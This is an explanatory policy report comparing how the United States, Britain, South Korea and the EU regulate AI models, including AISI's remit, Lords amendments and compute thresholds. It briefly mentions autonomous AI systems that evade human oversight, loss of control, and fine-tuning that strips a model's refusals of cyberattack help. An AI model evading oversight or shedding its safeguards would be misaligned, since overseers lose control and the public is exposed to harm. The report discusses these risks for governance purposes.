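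The November midterms changed who would write any such law, because Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They can block a bill that only removes state duties, but Trump can veto one that creates strong federal duties, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees room between these positions for a light federal law that deals with the main concerns. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours such a law. Smith also thinks a federal standard is possible, but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of majority.

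As of 6 December 2026, no federal statute overrides California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The outgoing Congress has until 3 January to pass one, when its unfinished bills lapse. The RAISE Act should take effect on 1 January.

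## The United Kingdom's case for testing without regulatory powers

British ministers rely on existing regulators and the AI Security Institute (AISI) to oversee AI. Regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority apply the law they already enforce to businesses that use AI, and can punish companies that break it, though they often know little about language models. AISI knows a great deal about these models and examines the most capable ones with their developers' consent, but it has no power to punish anybody. Supporters of the arrangement think each body does its own job better this way.

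### Regulators who know their sectors

In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government asked regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government did not create an AI regulator, and it did not put the principles into law, because ministers feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation and soon be out of date.

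The harm an AI system can do depends heavily on where people use it. The Financial Conduct Authority already supervises banks, so if a bank's assistant misleads a customer about overdraft charges, the regulator knows what the customer should have been told. A hospital that uses the same model to summarise patients' notes could miss an allergy, and health regulators understand that danger better than a financial regulator would. A single AI regulator would have to learn banking, medicine and every other field in which people use language models. The British approach of relying on existing regulators also avoids some arguments about what counts as AI, because a bank has the same duties whether or not its software meets the definition.

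The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper from the former Labour prime minister's think tank, praises this approach as adaptable but lists several weaknesses. Many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff to deal with AI. Some uses, such as educational software, have no regulator at all, while misinformation falls under several. The government had given existing regulators £10 million to build AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

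Sector regulators also have trouble regulating the developer. The Financial Conduct Authority can order the bank to fix its assistant, but it usually has no authority over the company that trained the underlying model. If the fault is in the model, every bank that uses it may have the same problem, and each can do little more than add its own safeguards or change supplier. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute suggested that the law may need to place duties on companies further up the supply chain.

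### A technical body that developers can trust

Sunak's government announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) argued that developers were testing their own models without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that some tests need secret knowledge that only governments have. For example, a chemist testing whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents has to know which advice would work.

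The department gave the new institute three tasks: evaluating advanced models, researching how to make them safer, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The last task is useful because competition law and commercial secrecy limit what rival developers can tell each other, so a weakness that one of them discovers may remain in the others' models. A government body that works with all of them can pass on a warning.

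The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AISI "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It also would not declare any model safe, because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. An official certificate could do harm if it were wrong, since a developer might point to it after an accident and customers might take fewer precautions.

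The case for not giving AISI regulatory powers resembles the American argument that companies share more when they cooperate voluntarily. AISI's researchers want access to models before release, often to versions with fewer safeguards than the public will get, and a developer may be reluctant to give that access to a body that could fine it. The Tony Blair Institute argued that regulatory powers would undermine AISI's position as a trusted technical adviser. It compared AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which companies respect for its expertise even though it does not regulate them.

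Britain also has less bargaining power than the EU or the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers are foreign too. A developer that disliked British demands could delay or withhold its model's release in the UK, and the country would lose the product and the chance to test it early.

AISI has kept its access to models so far. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with leading developers and the US government. This shows that developers will cooperate without a legal duty, but not how much they hold back. A developer may share one model and withhold another, or offer access too late for the results to affect the release.

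### From safety to security

The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under the Labour government elected the previous July. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in a written statement that it would concentrate on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would test models from any country, whether or not their developers published the parameters. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, added that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of the department would handle.

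Kyle said these had always been the institute's priorities, which was only partly true. The 2023 founding paper listed four priorities for early testing. One was "societal impacts", which included biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and public trust. The other three fit the new name well: dangerous capabilities, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer restrain what an AI system does. Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

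Five months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute had advised against defining AISI's role solely in terms of national security. It also wanted Parliament to make AISI an independent statutory body, so that ministers would have less control over it. It pointed to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that was supposed to become independent, never did, and lost effectiveness as a result.

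No statute sets out what AISI must do, so a minister could narrow its remit with a written statement, and a prime minister can reorganise the department around it. In 2026, Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where AISI had begun. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that the decision led to an urgent question in the Lords that July and to pressure on ministers to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. AISI outlived the department and issued the October announcement jointly with the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and a renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

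### The frontier AI bill that never came

Labour's 2024 election manifesto went beyond voluntary testing and proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill.

By September 2024 officials were drafting legislation. According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, it would have turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers and made developers' existing safety promises legally binding. Sixteen companies had made the main promises at a summit in Seoul that May. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, say in advance which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep below that level, and decide what to do if a model exceeded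 it.

These promises were difficult to turn into law because each company had promised to choose its own limits. A law that only required companies to have limits would let a careless developer set very loose ones, while a law that fixed the limits would need measurements that scientists had not yet agreed on. The Tony Blair Institute warned that some of the promises would be hard to turn into legal requirements, and that experts disagreed about which risks were most urgent. It advised Parliament to leave thresholds, model access and testing methods to specialist bodies that could update them.

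Politics also delayed the bill. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the *Guardian* reported that British ministers had postponed it to stay in line with his administration. Ministers then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which tied the rules for frontier models to a bitter dispute over whether developers may train on books and music without permission. The work lapsed before the change of prime minister in 2026, and no government bill on frontier AI reached Parliament.

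Lord Holmes, a Conservative backbench peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 to create an AI authority that would coordinate the existing regulators. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament closed for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, without government support.

### AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Members of the House of Lords had no AI bill to amend, so they turned to one about computer security. The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to protect essential public services and national security (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). Regulations from 2018 already require operators of services such as energy and water to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. The Bill would extend these regulations to data centres and firms that manage other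 organisations' computer systems. It reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

The Bill as introduced did not make clear whether it covered language models. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer known for her work on children's safety online, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a digital service. This was a "probing" amendment, which members use to make a minister explain what a bill means. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers proposals made up to 14 August.

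Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted to let ministers take "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network, and that the result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. Companies would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Failure to do so would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of any shutdown order, and a company could ask the High Court for relief if officials stepped in to enforce the rules.

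Another of his proposals, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would have given AISI powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules. The Tony Blair Institute had warned against this change because developers would then be showing unreleased models to the body that could punish them.

The government refused the amendments on AI companies in September 2026. A Grand Committee does not vote, and a single objection stops an amendment there, so the refusal is weak evidence of how many peers supported these ideas.

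### The government's own clause

Within weeks, ministers had moved closer to their critics' position. On 12 October they said they would explore changes to the Bill and wider cybersecurity rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. They also promised to look at how companies could report near misses, and to plan for incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and could cause damage faster than officials are used to responding.

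A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose was to help officials understand how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and to prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation (regulations made under an Act), after consulting industry.

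Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave a much broader account of the new clause. In her reading, it would let the government:

- inspect AI companies, wherever in the world they are based
- test their systems
- require developers to test their own models
- impose sanctions on companies that do not comply

The supply chain links language models to cybersecurity law. Smith argued that if an energy company or data centre uses a language model, both the model and its developer could fall under the Bill as a "critical supplier". This could cover the largest developers, since so many businesses use their models, as well as a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and has no contract with the energy company.

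The two accounts are compatible. Officials may well need to inspect the developer and run tests to find out why an AI system caused an incident, and a power written for that purpose could be broad enough to use for other purposes. Its practical scope would depend on the regulations, including which suppliers count as critical and whether officials may act before an incident occurs.

Smith also objected to the timing, because the government had introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, which left Parliament roughly a day to examine it. She warned that more regulation could lose Britain its early access to foreign models, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The findings only partly support her warning.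 Britain had no binding law on AI models when developers held back those releases, so other causes, such as data protection law or commercial choices, must explain at least some of the delays.

The clause was not law on 6 December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive royal assent and become law. Even then, developers would have to wait for the regulations to learn what the clause required of them.

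### Whether Britain needs a separate regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, argued in July 2026 that AISI's skill is partly wasted because AISI can discover that a model is dangerous but nobody is responsible for acting on that finding. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide their models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it identified harm.

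A House of Commons committee also called for a separate regulator. Its report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (HC 689, 18 November 2026), identified ten gaps in the British arrangements. Committee reports do not bind the government, although ministers normally reply to them in writing.

The proposal for a separate regulator largely avoids the objection to giving AISI powers. The Tony Blair Institute itself wanted binding risk-management and reporting duties for well-funded developers, and thought a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary. Its model for AISI was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data and is independent by statute, while the Information Commissioner has the power to punish misuse. The Institute therefore argued for keeping scientists separate from enforcers, which gives little support to a system without enforcement.

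Separating AISI from the regulator would still leave difficulties. If AISI passed its results to the regulator, a developer would have almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI could fine it. If AISI kept them to itself, the regulator would need its own testers, who are scarce and expensive. Britain has dealt with a similar problem in aviation. Its air accident investigators can demand evidence, but their job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and a different body regulates the airlines. A law could similarly give AISI a right of access to models and restrict how the regulator may use AISI's findings.

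Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would also rely on British scientific expertise. He told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Under current law, this is advice, and the developer decides whether its control of the risks is adequate.

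On the BBC on 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary spoke against mandatory testing. That position is consistent with the current voluntary system but harder to fit with the October clause if, as Smith reads it, the clause lets ministers order a developer to test its model. The government could reconcile the two by limiting such orders to models that essential services depend on, or to the aftermath of an incident, but it would have to write those limits into the regulations.

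## South Korea's case for a light binding law

South Korea's government shares the American and British worry that strict rules could hold back AI companies, but it decided that a law with modest duties would serve them better than no law. The AI Basic Act commits the state to supporting the industry and sets minimum requirements for safety and openness. Its purpose clause includes both protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness, according to the English translation in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

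### Nineteen bills in one

The first AI bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020. More than four years later, the parties agreed to merge 19 bills into one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol and at a time when the parties agreed on little else. The government promulgated the Act in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, giving companies a year to prepare.

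Several scandals had given legislators reasons to act. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the chatbot iLuda, which its makers suspended in 2021 within two weeks of launch because it used abusive language. In 2024, people on the messaging service Telegram used AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls.

Yoo Sang-im, then minister of science and ICT, mainly gave economic reasons for the law. He said it would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large public and private investments, 박 reported for MyDaily. He also hoped it would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers.

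### Early rules and small penalties

The ministry (MSIT) calls its approach the "principle of minimum necessary regulation", according to Digital Today. A company that knows its duties before it builds a product can design the product to meet them. Without a law, it has to guess what a future Assembly will require, and the next scandal might lead to a much harsher law. A law also lets a start-up show investors that it complies.

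Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, made a more modest case for it, saying it passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) also quotes him as saying the goal is to let people use AI "with a sense of trust". Officials would normally order a company to correct a breach before fining it, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

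Officials told reporters that South Korea was the first country to put safety duties for the most advanced models into law. The EU's duties for such models already applied, so the claim is true only if the EU is not counted as a country. South Korean newspapers usually call the Act the world's second general AI law.

Most of the Act is about the role of the state. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) list of articles has 46 entries, including those added by amendment. Seventeen are in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry, which covers topics such as training data, start-ups, data centres and help with selling abroad. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, deal mainly with what companies must do. Lawmakers' often repeated claim that 80 to 90% of the Act promotes industry is accurate only if it counts the articles on strategy and administration.

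Supporters see an advantage in putting everything in one law. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, by ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, praises the Act for putting one presidential committee in charge of national strategy and the allocation of funding. The government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before. But the same ministry now helps AI companies grow and decides whether to punish them. Companies that hope for its support have a reason to cooperate even when the fines are small. The ministry's wish to announce their success also gives it a reason to go easy on them.

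### Three groups of duties

Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label some of what it produces. Companies responsible for the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet other criteria, must identify and reduce their risks. Companies that offer AI for high-impact uses, such as hiring, lending and medical care, must manage the risks, keep people in charge and be able to explain the results.

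Some foreign companies must also appoint a local representative, so that the ministry has somebody in the country to deal with.

### Which texts bind companies

The ministry's notices rank between the decree and the guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the full hierarchy, based on the September 2025 drafts.

| Text | Who issues it | What it adds | Does it bind companies? |
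|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | National Assembly | The duties themselves | Yes |
| Enforcement Decree | President, after Cabinet approval | Thresholds, definitions and procedures | Yes |
| Notices | MSIT | How to carry out the duties for large models and high-impact uses | Yes, where the Act or decree leaves the detail to them |
| Guidelines | MSIT | Examples, checklists and forms | No |

Ignoring a checklist in the guidelines does not by itself break the law, but a company must still meet the duty the checklist explains. The ministry will probably judge compliance by its own guidelines, though a court could read the Act differently. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen calls the decree and guidelines the best available evidence of how the law will work, but expects them to change.

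Delays in writing the regulations under the Act weakened the promise of early rules. The ministry had planned to publish a draft decree by June 2025 but published it in September. It then took comments from 12 November to 22 December, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Companies had a year's notice of the Act but at most a month's of the final decree.

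### What the Act leaves out

The Act has no list of banned practices. The EU prohibits social scoring, for example, but in South Korea any prohibition would have to come from other laws, such as those on personal data. The Act also does not require licenses for new models or impose EU-style copyright duties on developers.

Other South Korean laws prohibit some harmful uses. Lee lists a ban on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, in the 90 days before a vote. Making sexual deepfakes to distribute them can lead to five years in prison, and viewing them is also a crime. These laws mainly punish people who make, spread or view the images. The Basic Act has no equivalent of the EU's new ban, which also covers companies that sell badly safeguarded tools for making them.

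양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the Act as a mixture of the European and American approaches that leans towards promoting industry, and criticises it for not addressing social security. The high-impact category includes public bodies' decisions about eligibility, so a system that checks benefit claims could fall under the general duties, but the Act has no rules specifically for welfare offices.

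### Amendments since it took effect

The Assembly passed the first substantial amendments on 30 December 2025, before the original Act took effect. Changes to the presidential committee and support for specialists applied from 22 January 2026. The rest took effect on 21 July, a week after the government approved the revised decree, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

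Public bodies must now give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services. Under the draft decree of May 2026, a product qualifies if the industry's official association confirms that it uses AI or the ministry names it in a notice. The amendments also let the state help "AI-vulnerable" people pay for AI services. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the draft included in this group disabled people, those over 65, job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region. Other provisions support start-ups and new research institutes.

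The July changes therefore add to the parts of the Act that promote AI and leave companies' main duties as they were. The amendment on training data passed in October does the same. ZDNet Korea reported that from April 2027, those who carry out government projects must use AI Hub, a public platform, to share the training data they produce, with exceptions for reasons such as trade secrets, privacy, copyright and national security.

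### Industry: too vague and too blunt

South Korean companies complain most about the term "high-impact AI". The Act lists the fields, but a system in one of them counts only if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies find it hard to tell which systems meet that test. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, said that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". In Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the definition confuses having a large impact with being dangerous. A system that sorts loan applications, for example, has a large impact even when it works well.

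The ministry has interpreted the term narrowly. According to Jie, it covers systems that make decisions without human intervention, and in January officials said that no service in the country met this description. The statute's definition, as CSET translates it, does not mention full automation. If a bank employee approves each of a system's recommendations, the system might fall outside the category on the ministry's reading, but a court could reject that reading.

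Small firms have fewer lawyers to work through such questions, and the duties do not vary with a company's size. In December 2025 Startup Alliance surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups, and 98% said they were not ready to comply. The decree was still in draft, and many of these firms may have few duties under the Act, so the result is less serious than it sounds. But it suggests that the firms did not feel they knew the rules early.

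ITIF's objections go further, and clearer guidelines would not resolve them. It wants the Assembly to abolish the labelling duty, arguing that watermarks are easy to damage and that labels do not stop fraud or disinformation. It would also drop the compute threshold, because the amount of computation does not reliably predict how dangerous a model is. It wants the country's AI Safety Institute to test models already in use. For high-impact systems, it wants ministries to require measurable results instead of paperwork.

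Labels can help people who come across AI content that wasn't meant to deceive them, though ITIF is right that a swindler will not keep a label on a fake video. ITIF's alternative to the compute threshold, testing models in use, can reveal real failures, but some users will already have suffered from those failures.

The ministry has addressed some of these complaints without changing the statute. It deferred most investigations and fines, as ITIF had recommended, and opened a support desk on the day the Act took effect. Companies can get confidential legal and technical advice there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *On Day One of the AI Basic Law, 'On-Site Support' Begins*. According to the legal directory Chambers, the ministry also clarified that the transparency duties do not apply to those who only use AI, allowed more flexible labels for content that stays inside a service, and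 planned a task force from February 2026 to review the Act.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has since cited the first year's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services, so its praise is better evidence that large companies can accept the Act than that the Act protects the public.

### Civil society: too little protection

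Civil society groups object that the same features make the law too weak. If, as the government also believed in January, no service counts as high-impact and no model counts as large enough, two of the three groups of duties apply to nobody. The maximum fine would matter little to a large company, and most fines are on hold. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably leave gaps and loopholes.

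Human rights lawyers add that the Act does little for people harmed by someone using AI. Lee gives the example of Grok, the xAI model that could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026. Under the Act, xAI would have had to label the images or risk a fine, but a label does not help the person pictured, who would have to rely on the criminal law against whoever made the image.

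The Act distinguishes a "user", who receives an AI product or service, from an "affected person", whose life, safety or rights the product or service significantly affects. If an employer buys a hiring tool, the employer can be the user and a rejected applicant only an affected person, so telling the user that the tool contains AI does not inform the applicant.

The ministry has answered these critics less specifically than it has answered companies. Kim described the Act as a starting point. The grace period has an exception for serious social harm, including human-rights violations, but an applicant who suspects an unfair rejection is unlikely to qualify for it.

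### The bills now before the Assembly

The nine bills that members filed last summer to amend the Act were all in committee or at an earlier stage on 7 August, according to 안. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Another would add AI that assigns or manages workers to the high-impact list. A third would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety, and a fourth would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do.

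On 2 September, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other members proposed a separate law on people's rights. ZDNet Korea reported that it would entitle people to an explanation of an AI decision, a review and help in obtaining redress, and would allow a new body to investigate violations and order corrections. The bill addresses the civil society objection more directly than any change to the Basic Act so far.

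Cha's bill may also conflict with the government's decision in November to amend existing laws before writing new ones. The National AI Strategy Committee had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to 김. The committee said that rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties, but that the government would legislate quickly if misuse of AI endangered people's lives or basic rights and existing law was inadequate. These principles guide ministries when they draft laws, but Assembly members can still pass Cha's bill if they think existing law already falls short.

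## Which companies and models each framework covers

In the EU and South Korea, a company's duties depend on its role. The two laws use some of the same words for different companies, which is awkward for companies active in both places. Developers of the most capable models must also check whether a model crosses a threshold, and the four frameworks differ on what that threshold measures and where it lies.

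### Providers, deployers and users

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a *provider* as a person or organization that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A bank that pays contractors to build an assistant and launches it under the bank's name is therefore the provider. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

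Korean law uses the category "AI business operator", which covers companies, organisations, individuals and state bodies in AI-related business, according to an English summary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university. An operator is an "AI developer" if it develops and provides AI, and an "AI deployer" if it offers products or services that use a developer's AI. A "user" receives those products or services.

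In the earlier example of a bank's customer-service assistant, the labels fall as follows:

| Company or person | EU AI Act | English versions of the Korean Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI developer |
| Software firm that sells the assistant | Provider of an AI system | AI deployer |
| Bank | Deployer | User, and possibly also AI deployer |
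| Bank's customer | No role that carries duties | User or affected person |

A contract that gives certain tasks to "the deployer" would thus mean the bank in Brussels and the software firm in Seoul.

The bank is the hardest to classify under Korean law. It is a user because it receives the assistant from the software firm, but it could also be an operator because it offers the assistant to its customers. A bank whose staff use a purchased tool to sort loan applications seems more like just a user. The difference matters because the Korean government says the Act applies to those who provide products and services, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*. Someone who builds an image generator purely as a hobby is not an operator. In the EU, the same bank would be a deployer and could have duties of its own.

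A company's corporate group can also determine who supervises it in the EU. The AI Office supervises products whose maker also trained the model. According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), this supervision generally extends to systems from other companies in the same group and to deployers inside that group. The bank in the example would remain under national authorities.

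### When a model counts as general-purpose

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally counts if it was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

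The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. It did not simply count parameters because compute also depends on the amount of training data. In its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³, which is above it.

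The test has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the compute threshold. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

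### Thresholds for the most capable models

In the EU, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model qualifies. The AI Omnibus did not change that figure, as the European Commission's *Article 51* (text of 27 July 2026) shows. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

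A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before the main training run begins. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Adding good safeguards does not take a model out of the category. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the developer manages them.

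South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, but exceeding it does not by itself establish that the safety duties apply. The US International Trade Administration lists two further criteria: use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. These give the ministry more room for judgement than a compute figure would. In the EU, by contrast, a developer above the threshold is covered unless it persuades the Commission otherwise.

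The US test for a "covered frontier model" measures cyber capabilities. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the administration acted after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The NSA decides whether each model is covered, but the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments share the task of developing the benchmark, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

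The benchmark tests for hacking, so the framework would presumably not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target the largest developers instead.

No British statute draws a line at all, so a developer there has no threshold to calculate and no classification to contest.

### A model with 400 billion parameters

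Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses all its parameters for every token. By the usual estimate, training takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a little over a third of South Korea's. A model of the same size would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

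The developer can check the figure against its hardware records using the Commission's second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The same training run would take about 66 days on 16,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and run at 40% of it.

The EU threshold counts compute from all activities meant to improve the model before its release, so both calculations leave some out. If the developer has a model write 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten for training, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the answers are publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count.

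The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%. This margin doesn't change the result for the model in the example, but a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and unknowingly crossed the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Framework | Test | Result for the 400-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | Covered |
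| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Presumed covered |
| South Korea, safety duties for large models | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further criteria | Not covered |
| United States, covered frontier model | Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Depends on the benchmark |
| United Kingdom | No statutory test | No legal classification |

### A second firm fine-tunes the model

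Suppose a software firm licenses this model and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose) on 100 billion tokens of legal documents, adjusting all the parameters. That takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the firm would have to train on more than five trillion tokens to exceed it. It used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the original. It is therefore not a model provider, although it is a system provider if it sells a legal assistant built on the modified model. The same compute would have been enough to make a new model general-purpose, but a modification is measured against the original model's compute.

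The limit is lower if the firm does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the developer used. For a systemic-risk model, it is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the firm would reach after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause its customers to count as model providers after less training.

A firm whose changes to a model exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and its own training data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

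The Commission uses a fraction because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would treat two firms differently for making the same modification to models of different sizes. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third, and says the rule is meant mainly for the future.

The rule is weak because a small amount of training can greatly change a model's risks. With only a tiny fraction of the original compute, a firm could fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, since they describe the fraction as indicative and base the test on a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, the European Commission's question-and-answer page says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically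 when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that read this page could reasonably conclude that it would not become a provider below that figure.

Firms often fine-tune a model through its developer's online service and never hold the parameters. It may then be unclear whether the firm or the developer has modified the model, and the Commission says control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding this. Eichen describes a related South Korean rule in terms of the change to the model. Under the decree and guidelines, "develop" covers some modifications of an existing model as well as building a new one.

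### Foreign companies and their representatives

Both binding laws apply to companies abroad. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, deployers located in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. The Act could cover a recruiter in Texas that ranks candidates for a German employer, even if the software runs only in Texas. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the test based on output difficult. A company may not know, for example, where a customer will use a report its system has written.

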